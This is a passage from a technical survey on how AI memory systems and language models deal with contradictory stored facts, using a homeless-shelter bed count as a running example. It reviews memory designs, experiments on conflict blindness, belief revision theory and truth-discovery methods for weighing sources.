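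Building the graph is slow. Chhikara and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system, reported that searches for newly added memories in Zep often failed at first and worked much better some hours later. Qin and Lu measured 15.6 seconds per chunk of text with a small model and 133 seconds with a larger one. But the larger model raised accuracy on simple questions from 15% to 77%, because the small one had failed to extract most of the facts.

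*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) also reports low scores for Graphiti on a suite of 385 cases about forgetting and replacing facts. Graphiti passed 24% of the cases on facts with a time qualifier, 13% of those on replacements in different wording, and 3% of those on compound facts. The scores partly depend on whether a store keeps the original wording. Graphiti's search results don't keep it, so the scores understate how well Graphiti tracks change.

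Related designs differ mainly in where they put the old fact. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several, including MemStrata, which replaces facts by fixed rules in a bi-temporal ledger, and TOKI, which keeps overridden facts in an audit record. Product comparisons can be misleading. For example, *Memanto* (2026), which presents a memory system with its own conflict detector, lists Zep as having no conflict detection, even though Zep's design uses a model to look for contradictions. Presumably this is because Zep resolves conflicts without reporting them.

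### Rewriting a summary

Some systems keep a running summary instead of separate notes, or alongside them. When new material arrives, a model rewrites the summary. For Alder Street it might write "The shelter has 60 beds", which silently overwrites the 40, or "The shelter has 40 to 60 beds", which blends the two figures. It might also write "The shelter has grown from 40 beds to 60", which is correct if a new floor opened but describes growth that never happened if the 60 was a newspaper's mistake.

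The answering model reads one short paragraph instead of many separate notes, but that paragraph keeps the date and source of each number only if every rewrite happens to include them.

Zep also keeps summaries, which a model updates when Zep merges duplicate entries for the same thing. The answering model can receive both the summary and the dated facts. Zep could therefore correctly mark a fact as no longer valid while the summary still gives the old figure of 40 beds. Tests of such a system should check both.

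The large AI companies also let models rewrite stored memories. OpenAI's background process, described earlier, changes a planned trip to a past one as time passes, though that example involves no disagreement between sources. Anthropic's memory tool for developers, released in September 2025, lets its model Claude create, edit and delete text files stored by the developer's own software. If Claude changes 40 to 60 in one of those files, the 40 is lost unless the developer keeps old versions. Google's Memory Bank for developers, announced in July 2025, uses its Gemini models to merge new information into existing memories and resolve contradictions as they do so. Builders using any of these tools should check whether the earlier value survives an edit, and for how long.

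### Truth maintenance and belief revision

Logicians and AI researchers studied how to update beliefs decades before language models existed. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes truth maintenance and belief revision as closely related to its memory design.

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stores each belief with the reasons for it. A belief is "in" (currently held) if at least one of its justifications is valid, and otherwise "out". Each justification lists which beliefs must be in and which must be out for it to be valid. For example, an assistant could hold "Alder Street has 60 beds" because "the newspaper reported 60" is in and "the newspaper withdrew its report" is out. If theNewspaper's withdrawal is later recorded as in, the justification fails and the belief about 60 beds goes out. So does any belief that depended on it alone, such as "Alder Street has room for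 a family of five tonight". If held beliefs contradict each other, the program traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions and drops one of those. The program keeps beliefs that are out, so they come back in when one of their justifications becomes valid again.

If a memory store corrects the bed count but not the note about the family, part of the error remains. *MemTX* (2026) describes a store in which withdrawing a record triggers a cascade of repairs. CUPMem, covered in a later section, also searches for notes that a change affects.

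Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published their theory of belief revision in 1985. It sets out what a rational change of belief must satisfy, whatever program carries it out. They represent beliefs as a set *K* of statements that contains everything that follows from them. If a new statement *p* is consistent with *K*, one adds it and draws the consequences, written *K* + *p*. If it isn't, one first contracts *K* until it no longer implies "not *p*", and then adds *p*:

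*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

To contract, one finds the largest subsets of *K* that don't imply "not *p*", selects the best of them, and keeps what the selected ones have in common. The selection requires judgement. On learning that Alder Street has 60 beds, one could give up either the count of 40 or the assumption that both documents refer to the same building. The theory also requires the revised set to contain *p*, so the newest statement is always accepted. That suits the operator's notice, but someone has to decide whether to believe the news article before revision starts.

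### Keeping both claims until someone asks

StateFuse, from July 2026, never edits or deletes an entry in its log, which holds evidence, claims, retractions and records of decisions. It stores the city's count as a claim with the subject "Alder Street", the attribute "beds", the value 40, a time, a confidence level and a link to the evidence. The operator's notice becomes a separate claim with the value 60. If two copies of the assistant have worked independently, StateFuse merges their logs by taking every entry that appears in either, and the order of arrival doesn't matter.

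To make the log usable, the software sets aside retracted claims and groups the rest by subject and attribute. Developers declare in advance which attributes can have only one value. They also declare when two values count as equal, so that "60" and "sixty" can be treated as the same value. If a single-valued attribute still has different values, the software lists them in a conflict set.

A component called the resolver chooses between conflicting claims only when something reads the memory. It can select a claim from the conflict set or abstain, but it can't change the log. A bad choice therefore affects only that answer, and the evidence remains intact for later reads.

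A retraction can target a single entry or a meaning, such as "Alder Street has 60 beds". Retracting a meaning cancels every matching claim, including copies that arrive later. In 13 test cases, retracting by entry alone recovered the right value in ten, and retracting by meaning recovered it in all 13. But if the figure of 60 is false this year and the shelter expands to 60 beds next year, the old retraction would apparently cancel the true report too, unless the developer had made the date part of what identifies the claim.

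StateFuse can recover any earlier claim, but as a result, a plain update looks like a conflict when the memory is read, until somebody retracts the older claim or the resolver compares the dates. When Volkov and colleagues reran an existing benchmark, they found that a very cautious resolver will then withhold an answer it could have given.

The team also used 50 synthetic tasks to test how storage affects an agent's actions. The agent had the same budget for checking facts before it acted, whichever store it used. One store collapsed conflicting claims into a single value. The others kept the claims and passed them to either a cautious resolver, which abstained when the evidence was close, or a bolder one.

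| Store | Success before checking | Success after checking | False-confident actions after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts kept, cautious resolver | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Conflicts kept, bolder resolver | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Conflicts collapsed | 40% | 60% | 40% |

With the cautious resolver, StateFuse scored the same as a plain list of current values, a store with provenance attached, and a raw log. The test therefore supports keeping conflicting claims and abstaining when they are close, but a builder could do both without StateFuse. With the bolder resolver, StateFuse still acted wrongly on one task in five, so keeping the claims is not enough if the resolver chooses too quickly. The researchers constructed all 50 tasks, so it is unknown how often real agents would meet similar ones.

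### Choosing now and keeping a way back

A store that resolves conflicts only when someone asks a question has to resolve the same conflict each time it comes up, and may resolve it differently. Qin and Lu's system, Provenant Memory (September 2026), avoids this by choosing a current value when a new fact arrives and linking it to whatever it replaced. A model picks one of six operations for each new fact.

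| What arrives | Operation | Current value afterwards | Other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's notice: a new floor has opened, 60 beds | Accept | 60 | 40, marked as superseded |
| Notice that the report of 60 was a mistake | Revoke | 40, restored through the link | 60, marked as revoked |
| Recount: there were 60 all along | Reject | 60 | 40, marked as wrong |
| City and operator give different counts on the same day | Contest | 40, marked as contested | 60, kept as an alternative |
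| A visit confirms the operator's 60 | Resolve | 60 | 40, marked as wrong |
| Another document repeats the current value | No change | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The right answer about last March is 40 after an accept and 60 after a reject. No operation covers the seasonal schedules. The store allows one current value per attribute, so it can hold both schedules only if extraction creates separate attributes, such as "winter beds" and "summer beds".

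In controlled tests where two reports conflicted and a later check resolved the conflict, the system gave the right value 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a raw log.

Ordinary conversation was much harder. Qin and Lu used 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that users had updated. Answering from the stored current values gave 52.6% accuracy, and 33.3% of the answers that could be checked for staleness were outdated. Searching the original messages instead raised accuracy to 69.2% and lowered the outdated share to 24.1%.

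The main problem was extraction. One user's figure changed from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the small model recorded neither number. A larger extraction model raised accuracy to 61.5%, but it kept giving the same attribute new names, so 20,141 facts were filed under 18,050 headings. An old value and its replacement were often under different headings, and the software never compared them.

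A simpler use of the same idea worked better. The system searched the original messages and had a model drop any message that a later one had replaced. Outdated answers fell from 24.1% to 9.3%, but accuracy also fell by about four points. The method lowers accuracy on questions such as "How many films have I watched?", because each new film looks like an update to the last. On all LongMemEval questions that require this kind of adding up, accuracy fell from 29.3% to 15.2%.

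Building the store also costs money upfront. Extraction with the small model took about 157,000 tokens per chat history. Qin and Lu estimate that a user would have to ask about 70 questions before the savings on reading covered that cost.

### When an old fact comes back

Provenant Memory and Graphiti both favour the claim that arrives later, even if it was written earlier. If the caseworker uploads the March directory again in December, either store may make 40 the current value. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tests this kind of re-reading, along with a guard against it. But if the new floor closes in December and the shelter really does go back to 40 beds, a guard that blocks old values will also block the true report. The document's date can distinguish the two cases, since the directory is still dated 1 March, but only if extraction kept that date. The experiment supplied the old statement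 deliberately, so it gives no estimate of how often old statements are re-read in practice.

Resolving conflicts by arrival order also disregards who made each claim. Qin and Lu acknowledge that their system doesn't weigh the authority of sources, so a stranger's comment could displace the operator's own count. If the old value is kept, it can be restored after such a mistake, but keeping old values creates a problem when a client asks the charity to delete her records. Marking a note as superseded leaves it in the store, so to comply, the software has to remove the note, its entry in the search index and every value derived from it.

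## What models do when contradictory passages are in front of them

Suppose the store has kept both bed counts and the search has found them, so the model receives "Alder Street shelter has 40 beds" and "Alder Street shelter has 60 beds" along with the caseworker's question. The model usually gives one number and doesn't mention the other. *Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı, 2026) uses its title phrase for this failure, in which a model receives incompatible evidence and returns a single answer without disclosing the conflict. Unlike a hallucination, the answer has support in the input, so a check that compares it with its source will pass it.

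### Three capitals of one country

*Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on what decides which answer a model gives. It adapts a standard long-document test, in which an experimenter hides one sentence (the "needle") in a long text (the "haystack") and asks the model about it. The paper's version hid three sentences that could not all be true. One question was "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?", and the text named Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith. All four names are invented, so no model could have learned an answer in training, and no answer was correct. The only good response was to report the disagreement or decline to choose.

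Each document contained about 5,000 words from Wikipedia plus the three claims. The 1,764 versions differed in how often each claim appeared (once, twice or five times), the order of the claims and which name came where. The claims appeared side by side or spread out, at the beginning, middle or end of the text. The questions were about geography, history or biology, and the surrounding article was on a related topic, such as capital cities, or an unrelated one, such as the 2012 Formula One season.

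They recorded what each model wrote in reply. For the eight open models they also computed the probability that the model assigned to each of the three names, and used a regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of a name coming out on top. An odds ratio of 1 means that a factor made no difference. If three claims are otherwise equally likely, an odds ratio of *r* for one of them raises its chance from one in three to

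*r* / (*r* + 2).

The last column of the table gives the odds ratio for a claim that appeared five times instead of once. For the two OpenAI models, this ratio comes from the written answers because OpenAI's interface did not supply the probabilities. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | Gave one answer | Gave several | Declined or expressed doubt | Odds ratio for five mentions |
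|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 94.0% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 21.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.4% | 14.6% | 9.0% | 5.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.6% | 22.2% | 13.2% | 8.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 24.6% | 5.8% | 12.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 22.2% | 0.9% | 63.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 30.7% | 0.3% | 2.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 25.89 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.5% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 7.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 28.39 |
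| GPT-4.1 nano | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 9.96 |

On average, the models gave a single answer 82.6% of the time, named several candidates 14.2% of the time, and declined or expressed doubt 3.1% of the time.

Repetition was the most consistent influence on which answer the models gave. By the formula above, five mentions raise a claim's chance to 54% in Llama 3.3 70B and 97% in Llama 3.1 8B. Repetition can still strongly affect the 70B model. In its written answers, the odds ratio for five mentions was 138 when the claims were grouped together at the start of the document, and about 3 when they were spread evenly through it. The size of the effect depends heavily on the layout, but its direction rarely changes.

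In a memory system, old facts have had longer to accumulate mentions, so a model that favours repeated claims will tend to choose them over newer ones. For example, a client's former address may appear in notes from a dozen conversations and the new one in a single note. A store that appends everything makes the problem worse.

Position also mattered, but its effect varied with the model and the layout. The paper's abstract lists recency among the "strong and consistent" biases, but its detailed results show no general preference for the last claim. Qwen 2.5 32B favoured the second and third claims over the first. Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to choose the third when the claims came at the start of the document, but chose it 69.7% of the time when they were spread out near the end. Gemma 2 27B chose the last claim 96% of the time in that layout, while position barely affected Qwen 2.5 7B.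 A builder therefore can't rely on putting the most trusted note last without testing the particular model.

Even the made-up names affected the models' choices. In geography questions, Llama 3.1 8B's odds of choosing Zequarith were about a twelfth of its odds of choosing Dralveth. Qwen 2.5 32B also disfavoured Zequarith as the name of a capital, but mildly preferred it as the name of a biological genus. Answers shouldn't depend on such preferences, but the prompts included no instructions about dates or sources to override them.

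Kurfalı and Östling repeated the experiment on four models with other invented names, with questions about economics and sport, and with real countries as candidate winners of the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest. Mentioning a claim five times raised its odds in every case.

By contrast, in a trial with the first 50 documents, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to commit to one answer. The experimenters did not run them on the rest, citing this consistency and their budget. The table therefore covers only open models and OpenAI's cheaper ones, and the best models of the time might have done much better.

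### Does a newer model notice?

The follow-up study, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026), suggests that the answer depends a good deal on how the user asks. Östling and Kurfalı tested 12 models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. They hid two conflicting sentences in real news articles. One article quoted John Delcroft, "the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax", and another gave the same role to a John with a different surname. They then asked each model who the singer was, ending the question with an instruction to answer with only the full name.

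With only about 1,000 words of text to read, GPT-5.2 mentioned both names in 2 of 3,000 queries. When the experimenters dropped the instruction about the full name, it mentioned both in 1,113 of 3,000. The same change raised the count for the much smaller GPT-5 nano from 1 to 367. The near-zero scores are thus partly due to the instruction, since a model that has to reply with one name can't add that the sources differ. But even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 left out the conflict 63% of the time.

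These results don't show that GPT-5.2 is worse than GPT-4o. Three sentences about an imaginary country stand out in a Wikipedia article, especially when adjacent, but a name in a news story doesn't. Some of the new contradictions are also less clear-cut. A newspaper can have two editors and an organisation can change its chairman, so a model could reasonably treat some of these cases as consistent. Östling and Kurfalı also ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting, which is cheap and common in retrieval but may understate what the models can do.

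Models do better when asked to look for contradictions. Östling and Kurfalı cite a 2025 study in which leading models, with extended reasoning, found about 60% of the contradictory statements experimenters had inserted. When the same models searched real documents, about half of the contradictions they reported were genuine. Finding conflicts is therefore a different task from answering a question whose sources conflict, and a good score on one is weak evidence of ability at the other.

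With longer inputs, some models also failed by giving neither name. When the input was 25,000 words long, Yi-1.5 9B did this in 1,316 of 2,400 queries and Mistral NeMo in 1,061. GPT-5.2 did so only twice, but it mentioned both names just 13 times.

The study mainly tested whether the language of a claim affects which of two contradictory claims a model chooses. Each pair of documents was identical except that the two claims swapped languages. If the model switched claims and so stayed with the same language, language had determined its answer. With 25,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 stayed with English over Russian 80 times and with Russian over English 6 times. Östling and Kurfalı put the maximum at 1,200 comparisons for each pair of languages and conclude that other factors decide at least 90% of cases. But their design gives 120 (four kinds of question, six pairs of surnames and five languages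 for the question), so language determined the answer in about 72% of the English-Russian comparisons.

Taken together, the 12 models chose Russian claims less often than conflicting claims in each of the other languages, although they could generally find a Russian claim when nothing contradicted it. The language of the question also affected the choice. Where language decided the answer, GPT-5.2 chose the Russian claim 67% of the time when asked in Russian, and 9% to 20% of the time when asked in Chinese, German, English or Turkish. Two caseworkers who ask the same question about the same bilingual file in different languages could therefore get different bed counts, and neither would learn of the other count.

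No one yet knows why the conflict disappears. Kurfalı lists three possibilities: the model never represents the conflict internally, it represents the conflict early in processing and then loses it, or it represents the conflict but something like repetition overrides it. A prompt that tells the model to compare its sources might help if the information is there, but probably not if the model never represented the conflict.

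### Contradictions that people wrote

Invented facts give an experimenter control, but real contradictions are often less direct. They are also common. Kurfalı cites an estimate that about 3.3% (±1.7 percentage points) of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it.

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 253 questions, each paired with two Wikipedia passages that support different answers. Because both passages come from the same encyclopedia, neither has the more trustworthy source. Models are expected to present both answers. Across more than 3,500 human judgements of answers from five models of the time, all five struggled to reflect the contradiction.

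The models did especially poorly on implicit conflicts. A conflict is explicit when the passages state different values, such as "40 beds" and "60 beds", and implicit when the reader has to work something out first. For example, if one document gives Alder Street 40 beds and another describes three floors with 20 beds each, the contradiction appears only after multiplying. The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest because newer models reason far better, but the distinction still matters when writing a test. Software that compares stored values for the same attribute will also miss this conflict unless the extraction step has already calculated the total.

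A search also usually returns more than two passages. With more passages, a test could separately score whether the system groups them by the answer they support, how many of the different answers its response includes, and how many of the reasons behind those answers it includes. The reply "Sources give 40 or 60 beds" includes both answers but leaves out the new floor, which the caseworker needs to know about to choose between them.

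*ConflictScore* (2026) splits long answers into separate claims and checks each claim against every document. This catches answers whose claims each have a source but are contradicted by other retrieved documents. Prompting for balance made mid-2026 models more aware of conflicts, but they still often gave overconfident answers when the contradiction was clear.

### Who said it, and how recently

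Models tend to favor claims from more credible sources, but not reliably. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims from different kinds of source and found that they clearly preferred the more credible sources, even when they could abstain. However, repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference, and prompting did not sufficiently correct this.

The result seems to contradict the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues described earlier, in which models barely distinguished reliable news sites from unreliable ones. The different set-ups may explain this. *Whose Facts Win?* presented two competing sources, so the model could compare them, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues gave the model one site's figure after it had produced its own. A model may be able to rank two sources but still judge poorly how much weight a single source deserves.

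Repetition can be good evidence when the sources are independent, as when three inspectors each visit Alder Street and count 60 beds. Three websites that copy the city's list add no evidence to it. Removing duplicates before the model sees them would deal with the copies, but *Whose Facts Win?* warns that doing so without regard to the source would be inappropriate, and that duplicates are harder to identify in real collections than in an experiment. The system has to know where each claim originally came from, which the model can't determine from the text alone.

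Models can also give recency more weight than reliability. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) generated imaginary cases in which a risk rose or fell over time. They described each case in a series of numbers and a written summary, then altered one of the two so that it pointed to the wrong decision. The open models they tested followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit labels about which evidence was reliable. Some favoured text and others favoured numbers. The models could also rely too much on a forecast from an outside tool, even when the evidence in front of them contradicted it.

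If this carries over to stored notes, a model may still favor a November comment over an official count from March, even when the comment is labeled "unverified". The next section covers methods that make this weighing more reliable.

### The pull of training

What a model learned in training can affect which of two contradictory passages it follows. *ClashEval* (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions with retrieved text that contained wrong answers. The models abandoned their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the wrong value was wildly implausible, and more often when they were initially unsure. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024) found that models also tended to accept a coherent passage that contradicted what they had learned. But when the input also included information that agreed with their training,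 they strongly favored it.

The second situation is the relevant one here because the caseworker's file contains both claims. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) studied it with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was given one passage that agreed with its belief and one that contradicted it, and was supposed to report both answers. The contradicting passage was either plausible or implausible. For example, if a model believed that an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible passage attributed them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party. All five models did better when the contradicting passage was implausible. Sun and colleagues infer that models follow whichever passage seems more plausible. Another possible explanation is that a claim as odd as a dance party on Phobos makes the conflict harder to overlook.

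The effect persisted when Sun and colleagues told the models to answer only from the passage. Accuracy was still highest when the passage agreed with the model's prior knowledge, lower when it plausibly contradicted that knowledge, and lowest when it was absurd.

Facts that change over time are the most common practical case, because models answer questions after their training has ended. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) found that models often commented on the passage of time when a fact had changed, and almost never when it was stable. These comments rarely affected the final answer. Prompting the models to consider whether a fact could change led to more comments but did not improve accuracy. Smaller models mostly failed to detect the conflict, while larger ones detected it but gave answers that did not follow their own judgement. The larger models' behaviour fits Kurfalı's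 third possibility, although a model's written reasoning is not direct evidence of its internal processing.

Studies differ on how strong the pull is. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two benchmarks that had reached opposite conclusions about whether supplied text updates changeable facts more easily than stable ones. It found that the answer varied with the dataset, the measure and the size of the model. One of the benchmarks had identified changeable facts by counting Wikipedia edits, so it classed some stable facts as changeable, such as who directed a film.

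Supplying the new fact can even make answers worse if the model has to reason with it. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models given updated facts for multi-step problems sometimes did worse than models given none, and that more updates made the results worse still. A caseworker's question about which shelters could take a family of five is such a problem, because the model has to carry a new bed count through several steps. What the model learned in training interferes only if the training data covered those shelters, which is unlikely for small local ones.

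### Blending

In the experiments so far, models choose a side far more often than they report the conflict. These experiments provide little evidence about blending, partly because the answers are names, and a model cannot average Dralveth and Zequarith. The answers that Kurfalı and Östling classed as "mixed" listed several names without merging them. To observe blending, an experiment needs answers that are numbers, degrees or opinions.

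*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a summary of many documents reflects their overall balance. It uses film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, which publishes a short critics' consensus for each film, and systematic reviews, which combine the results of medical trials. A summary of mostly favourable film reviews should be favourable, and removing most of the negative reviews should make it more so. A summary of medical trials should indicate whether, on balance, they suggest that the treatment works.

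The summarisers of the time only partly managed this. Their summaries changed too much when the same documents were reordered, and too little when the mix of positive and negative documents changed. A summariser that is insensitive to the mix could always produce lukewarm summaries, which are blends in the sense used here, but it could also always produce enthusiastic ones. The experiment measured how well summaries matched the overall balance of the documents and did not count invented compromises separately.

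Some merging is correct, and a test has to allow for it. Medical researchers routinely combine trials into a single estimate that no one trial reported. A common method weights each result *x* by how precise it is:

pooled estimate = Σ(*w* × *x*) / Σ*w*, where *w* = 1 / (standard error)².

Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points with a standard error of 1, and another finds 8 points with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1 and 0.25, and the pooled estimate is (4 + 2) / 1.25 = 4.8 points. This middle value is legitimate because both trials estimate the same quantity, chance explains much of the difference, and anyone can check the method. If the trials gave different doses to different patients, pooling them would need further justification.

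None of this holds for the shelter, because the city's 40 and the operator's 60 are not noisy measurements of a true value of 50. If either count is right, 50 is wrong. But if each count has an even chance of being right, answering 50 gives an expected squared error of 100, while answering either 40 or 60 gives 200. A scorer that rewards closeness would therefore give 50 a better expected score than either count.

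Values can also differ without conflicting. *DataRecycle* (2026), a system that assembles tables of data from scattered web pages, represents each reported number as an interval that reflects its precision. "About 60" and "58" can then be compatible counts of the same thing, and the system displays the more precise figure while keeping the records behind both. It doesn't treat precision as proof of accuracy. If the intervals don't overlap, a language model checks the original texts for the cause, such as an extraction error. When the sources really do contradict each other, the system shows the competing values and lets the user decide, so it never needs to produce a number that lies between two sources.

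This suggests a workable way to distinguish pooling from blending. A merged answer is justified if the claims are compatible, or if they estimate the same quantity and the answer includes the method used to combine them. Similarly, if a group of engineers is divided, "Most of the engineers consider 60 safe, but two object to the single staircase" is a fair summary, while "The engineers consider about 50 safe" attributes to them a view that none of them holds.

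There is little direct evidence of blending in memory systems. The experiments on stores in the previous section mostly counted correct and outdated answers, so an invented middle value would have counted as another error. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how far a model's number moved towards a figure from a news site, but an average movement of one tenth of the way could mean that the model shifted slightly every time or that it adopted the site's figure once in ten trials. Telling these apart requires the individual answers. Blends seem most likely in summary-based memories, because a model repeatedly rewrites the same paragraph, but how often they occur there is unknown.

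## Methods for weighing and reconciling sources at answer time

A model that receives contradictory passages without further help usually picks one side, often the claim that appears more frequently in them. A developer can weigh the claims in ordinary software before the model writes, or change what the model reads and the steps it follows. The simplest such change, described earlier, is to tell the model which kind of conflict it faces. The more involved methods below all assume that the store still holds both claims and that the search found them.

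| Method | What it needs beforehand | Cost per question | True answers it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest claim | A date on every claim | Almost nothing | One |
| Majority vote | A way to recognise equal values | Almost nothing | One |
| Fixed source priority | A ranking of sources | Almost nothing | One |
| Learned source reliability | Known answers, or many questions that several sources cover | From almost nothing to one model call per source | One |
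| One agent per document | Nothing | Up to 18 model calls for five documents | Several |
| Detecting the conflict first | Usually labelled examples of conflicts | A few model calls, or a much longer answer | Depends on the kind of conflict |

### Fixed rules

Database engineers had to merge contradictory records long before language models existed. *Data Fusion*, a conference tutorial by Dong and Naumann (2009), lists simple rules for doing this and an attribute that suits each, such as the most recent value for an address, a majority vote for a rating, and the motor-vehicle department's record for a date of birth. Another rule, "escalate", exports the conflicting values instead of choosing between them. Choosing a rule for each attribute is useful because no single rule suits a whole store.

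Fixed priority works well when one source has real authority over an attribute, but ranking sources by type is cruder. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) starts with preset reliability weights, including 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations and 0.50 for blogs. With these weights, the city's March count of 40 beds at Alder Street would outrank the operator's November notice of a new floor. A priority rule should therefore apply only to claims about the same period.

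The system can also adjust its weights. After ten questions with simulated feedback, the weight for government sources had risen to 0.995, while the weight for blogs hadn't changed because no blog had reached the top five results. If a type of source starts with a low weight, that weight may therefore never rise.

### An audit against two newspapers

Probability theory gives a better way to combine sources of unequal quality. Suppose an audit that is right 90% of the time lists Alder Street as having 40 beds, and two press reports, each right 60% of the time, list it as having 60. Suppose also that 40 and 60 are the only possible counts, that both were equally likely beforehand, and that the three sources err independently.

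If the true number is 40, the audit is right and both reports are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is 60, the audit is wrong and both reports are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds in favour of 40 are

0.144 / 0.036 = 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1.

So 40 has an 80% chance of being right, although most sources report 60. Outweighing the audit would take six independent press reports. Because 80% is below the 90% threshold in the earlier example on caveats, the assistant should add that two newspapers report 60.

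If one newspaper copied the other, the second report adds no evidence, and the odds rise to 9 × 2/3 = 6 to 1.

A weighted vote gives the same result if each source's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(*A* / (1 − *A*)), where *A* is its accuracy. The audit then gets 2.20 and each report 0.41. Adding up the raw accuracies instead gives 0.9 for 40 and 1.2 for 60, which picks the wrong number.

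The assumption of only two candidates matters a great deal. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, give a version for *n* equally likely wrong values, in which each source multiplies the odds of its value by *n* × *A* / (1 − *A*). The odds for 40 against 60 become

9*n* / (1.5*n*)² = 4 / *n*.

With ten possible wrong values, the answer depends on whether the newspapers worked independently. If they did, the odds favour 60 by 2.5 to 1, because two newspapers would rarely make the same mistake independently. But if one copied the other, the odds are 9*n* / 1.5*n*, which is still 6 to 1 in favour of 40.

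For a bed count, the effective *n* is probably much smaller than the wide range of possible numbers, because real errors cluster. For instance, two reporters could separately take 60 from the same outdated plan.

### Learning how reliable each source is

The accuracies were given in the example, but a builder usually has to estimate them. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) covers a field that grew out of the need to resolve conflicts among many noisy sources. Its methods rate a source as more reliable if its claims seem true, and a claim as more likely to be true if reliable sources make it. Because each estimate depends on the other, a program can start by trusting every source equally and taking a vote on each question. It then weights each source by how often it agrees with the winning answers and votes again, repeating this until the weights settle. TruthFinder, by Yin and colleagues,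 was an early program that took source accuracy into account.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply the idea to RAG. Their system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately and has a model answer from that source alone. It discards answers that the source's text doesn't support and groups answers with the same meaning. For each source, it calculates *w*, the share of the remaining answers that match the weighted vote. With *N* sources, the source's next weight is

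*v* = *N* × *w* − 1.

After this preparation, RA-RAG answers a new question using a few of the most reliable sources that contain relevant text. It needs no human fact-checking, and it consistently beat ordinary baselines on simulated sources of varying reliability.

In the Alder Street example, this formula gives the audit a weight of 1.7 and the two newspapers a combined 1.6. RA-RAG would pick 40, but by a much narrower margin than the odds justify. It also gives each source a single score, although a newspaper can be more reliable on council votes than on bed counts. RA-RAG scores sources by agreement and has no step for finding copies, so websites that copy each other would raise each other's scores.

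### Finding copies by their mistakes

Dong and colleagues use the values that sources share to detect copying. Many independent sources will agree on a true value because there is only one. Two sources rarely give the same false value unless one copied the other.

Their main test uses a 20% error rate, 100 possible wrong values, and copiers that copy 80% of their values. With these settings, a shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true value. Two independent sources give the same wrong value with probability 0.2² / 100 = 0.0004, but if one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.16. Each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, while each shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2. Each disagreement divides them by five.

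Finding the true values and finding which sources copy from others each depend on the other, so the program alternates between the two. In one small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is always right, but two others copy from a third that makes mistakes, and a plain vote gets three of the employers wrong. Detecting the copying corrects two of these errors, and also accounting for each source's accuracy corrects the third.

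The main test used 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookshops. For 100 of the books, the team checked the listed authors against the cover. A majority vote gave the correct list of authors for 71. Weighting shops by accuracy alone raised this to 79, detecting copies alone raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. Treating similar lists as partial support for each other brought it to 89. But in a simulation with many copiers, weighting by accuracy without looking for copies did worse than a plain vote, because the copied sources appeared accurate.

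The method assumes that facts don't change, so honest sources that are all out of date can look like copies of one another. If three directories still list 40 beds after the new floor opens, they share an error that none of them copied. Coordinated deception is also hard to catch. Four colluding sources that were right about everything else were enough to get one false value accepted against 25 other sources, though getting five false values accepted took more than 700.

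A small file rarely contains enough overlap to detect copying. Comparing the wording doesn't solve this, because in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) a text-similarity detector never recognised an article as a copy once a language model had rewritten it. It is better to record at write time where each report got its figure, such as "according to the operator's press release".

Sources can also be partly dependent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) quotes a formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance. If the errors have correlation *ρ*, then *k* sources are worth

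*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8 independent reports, and no number of reports is worth more than two.

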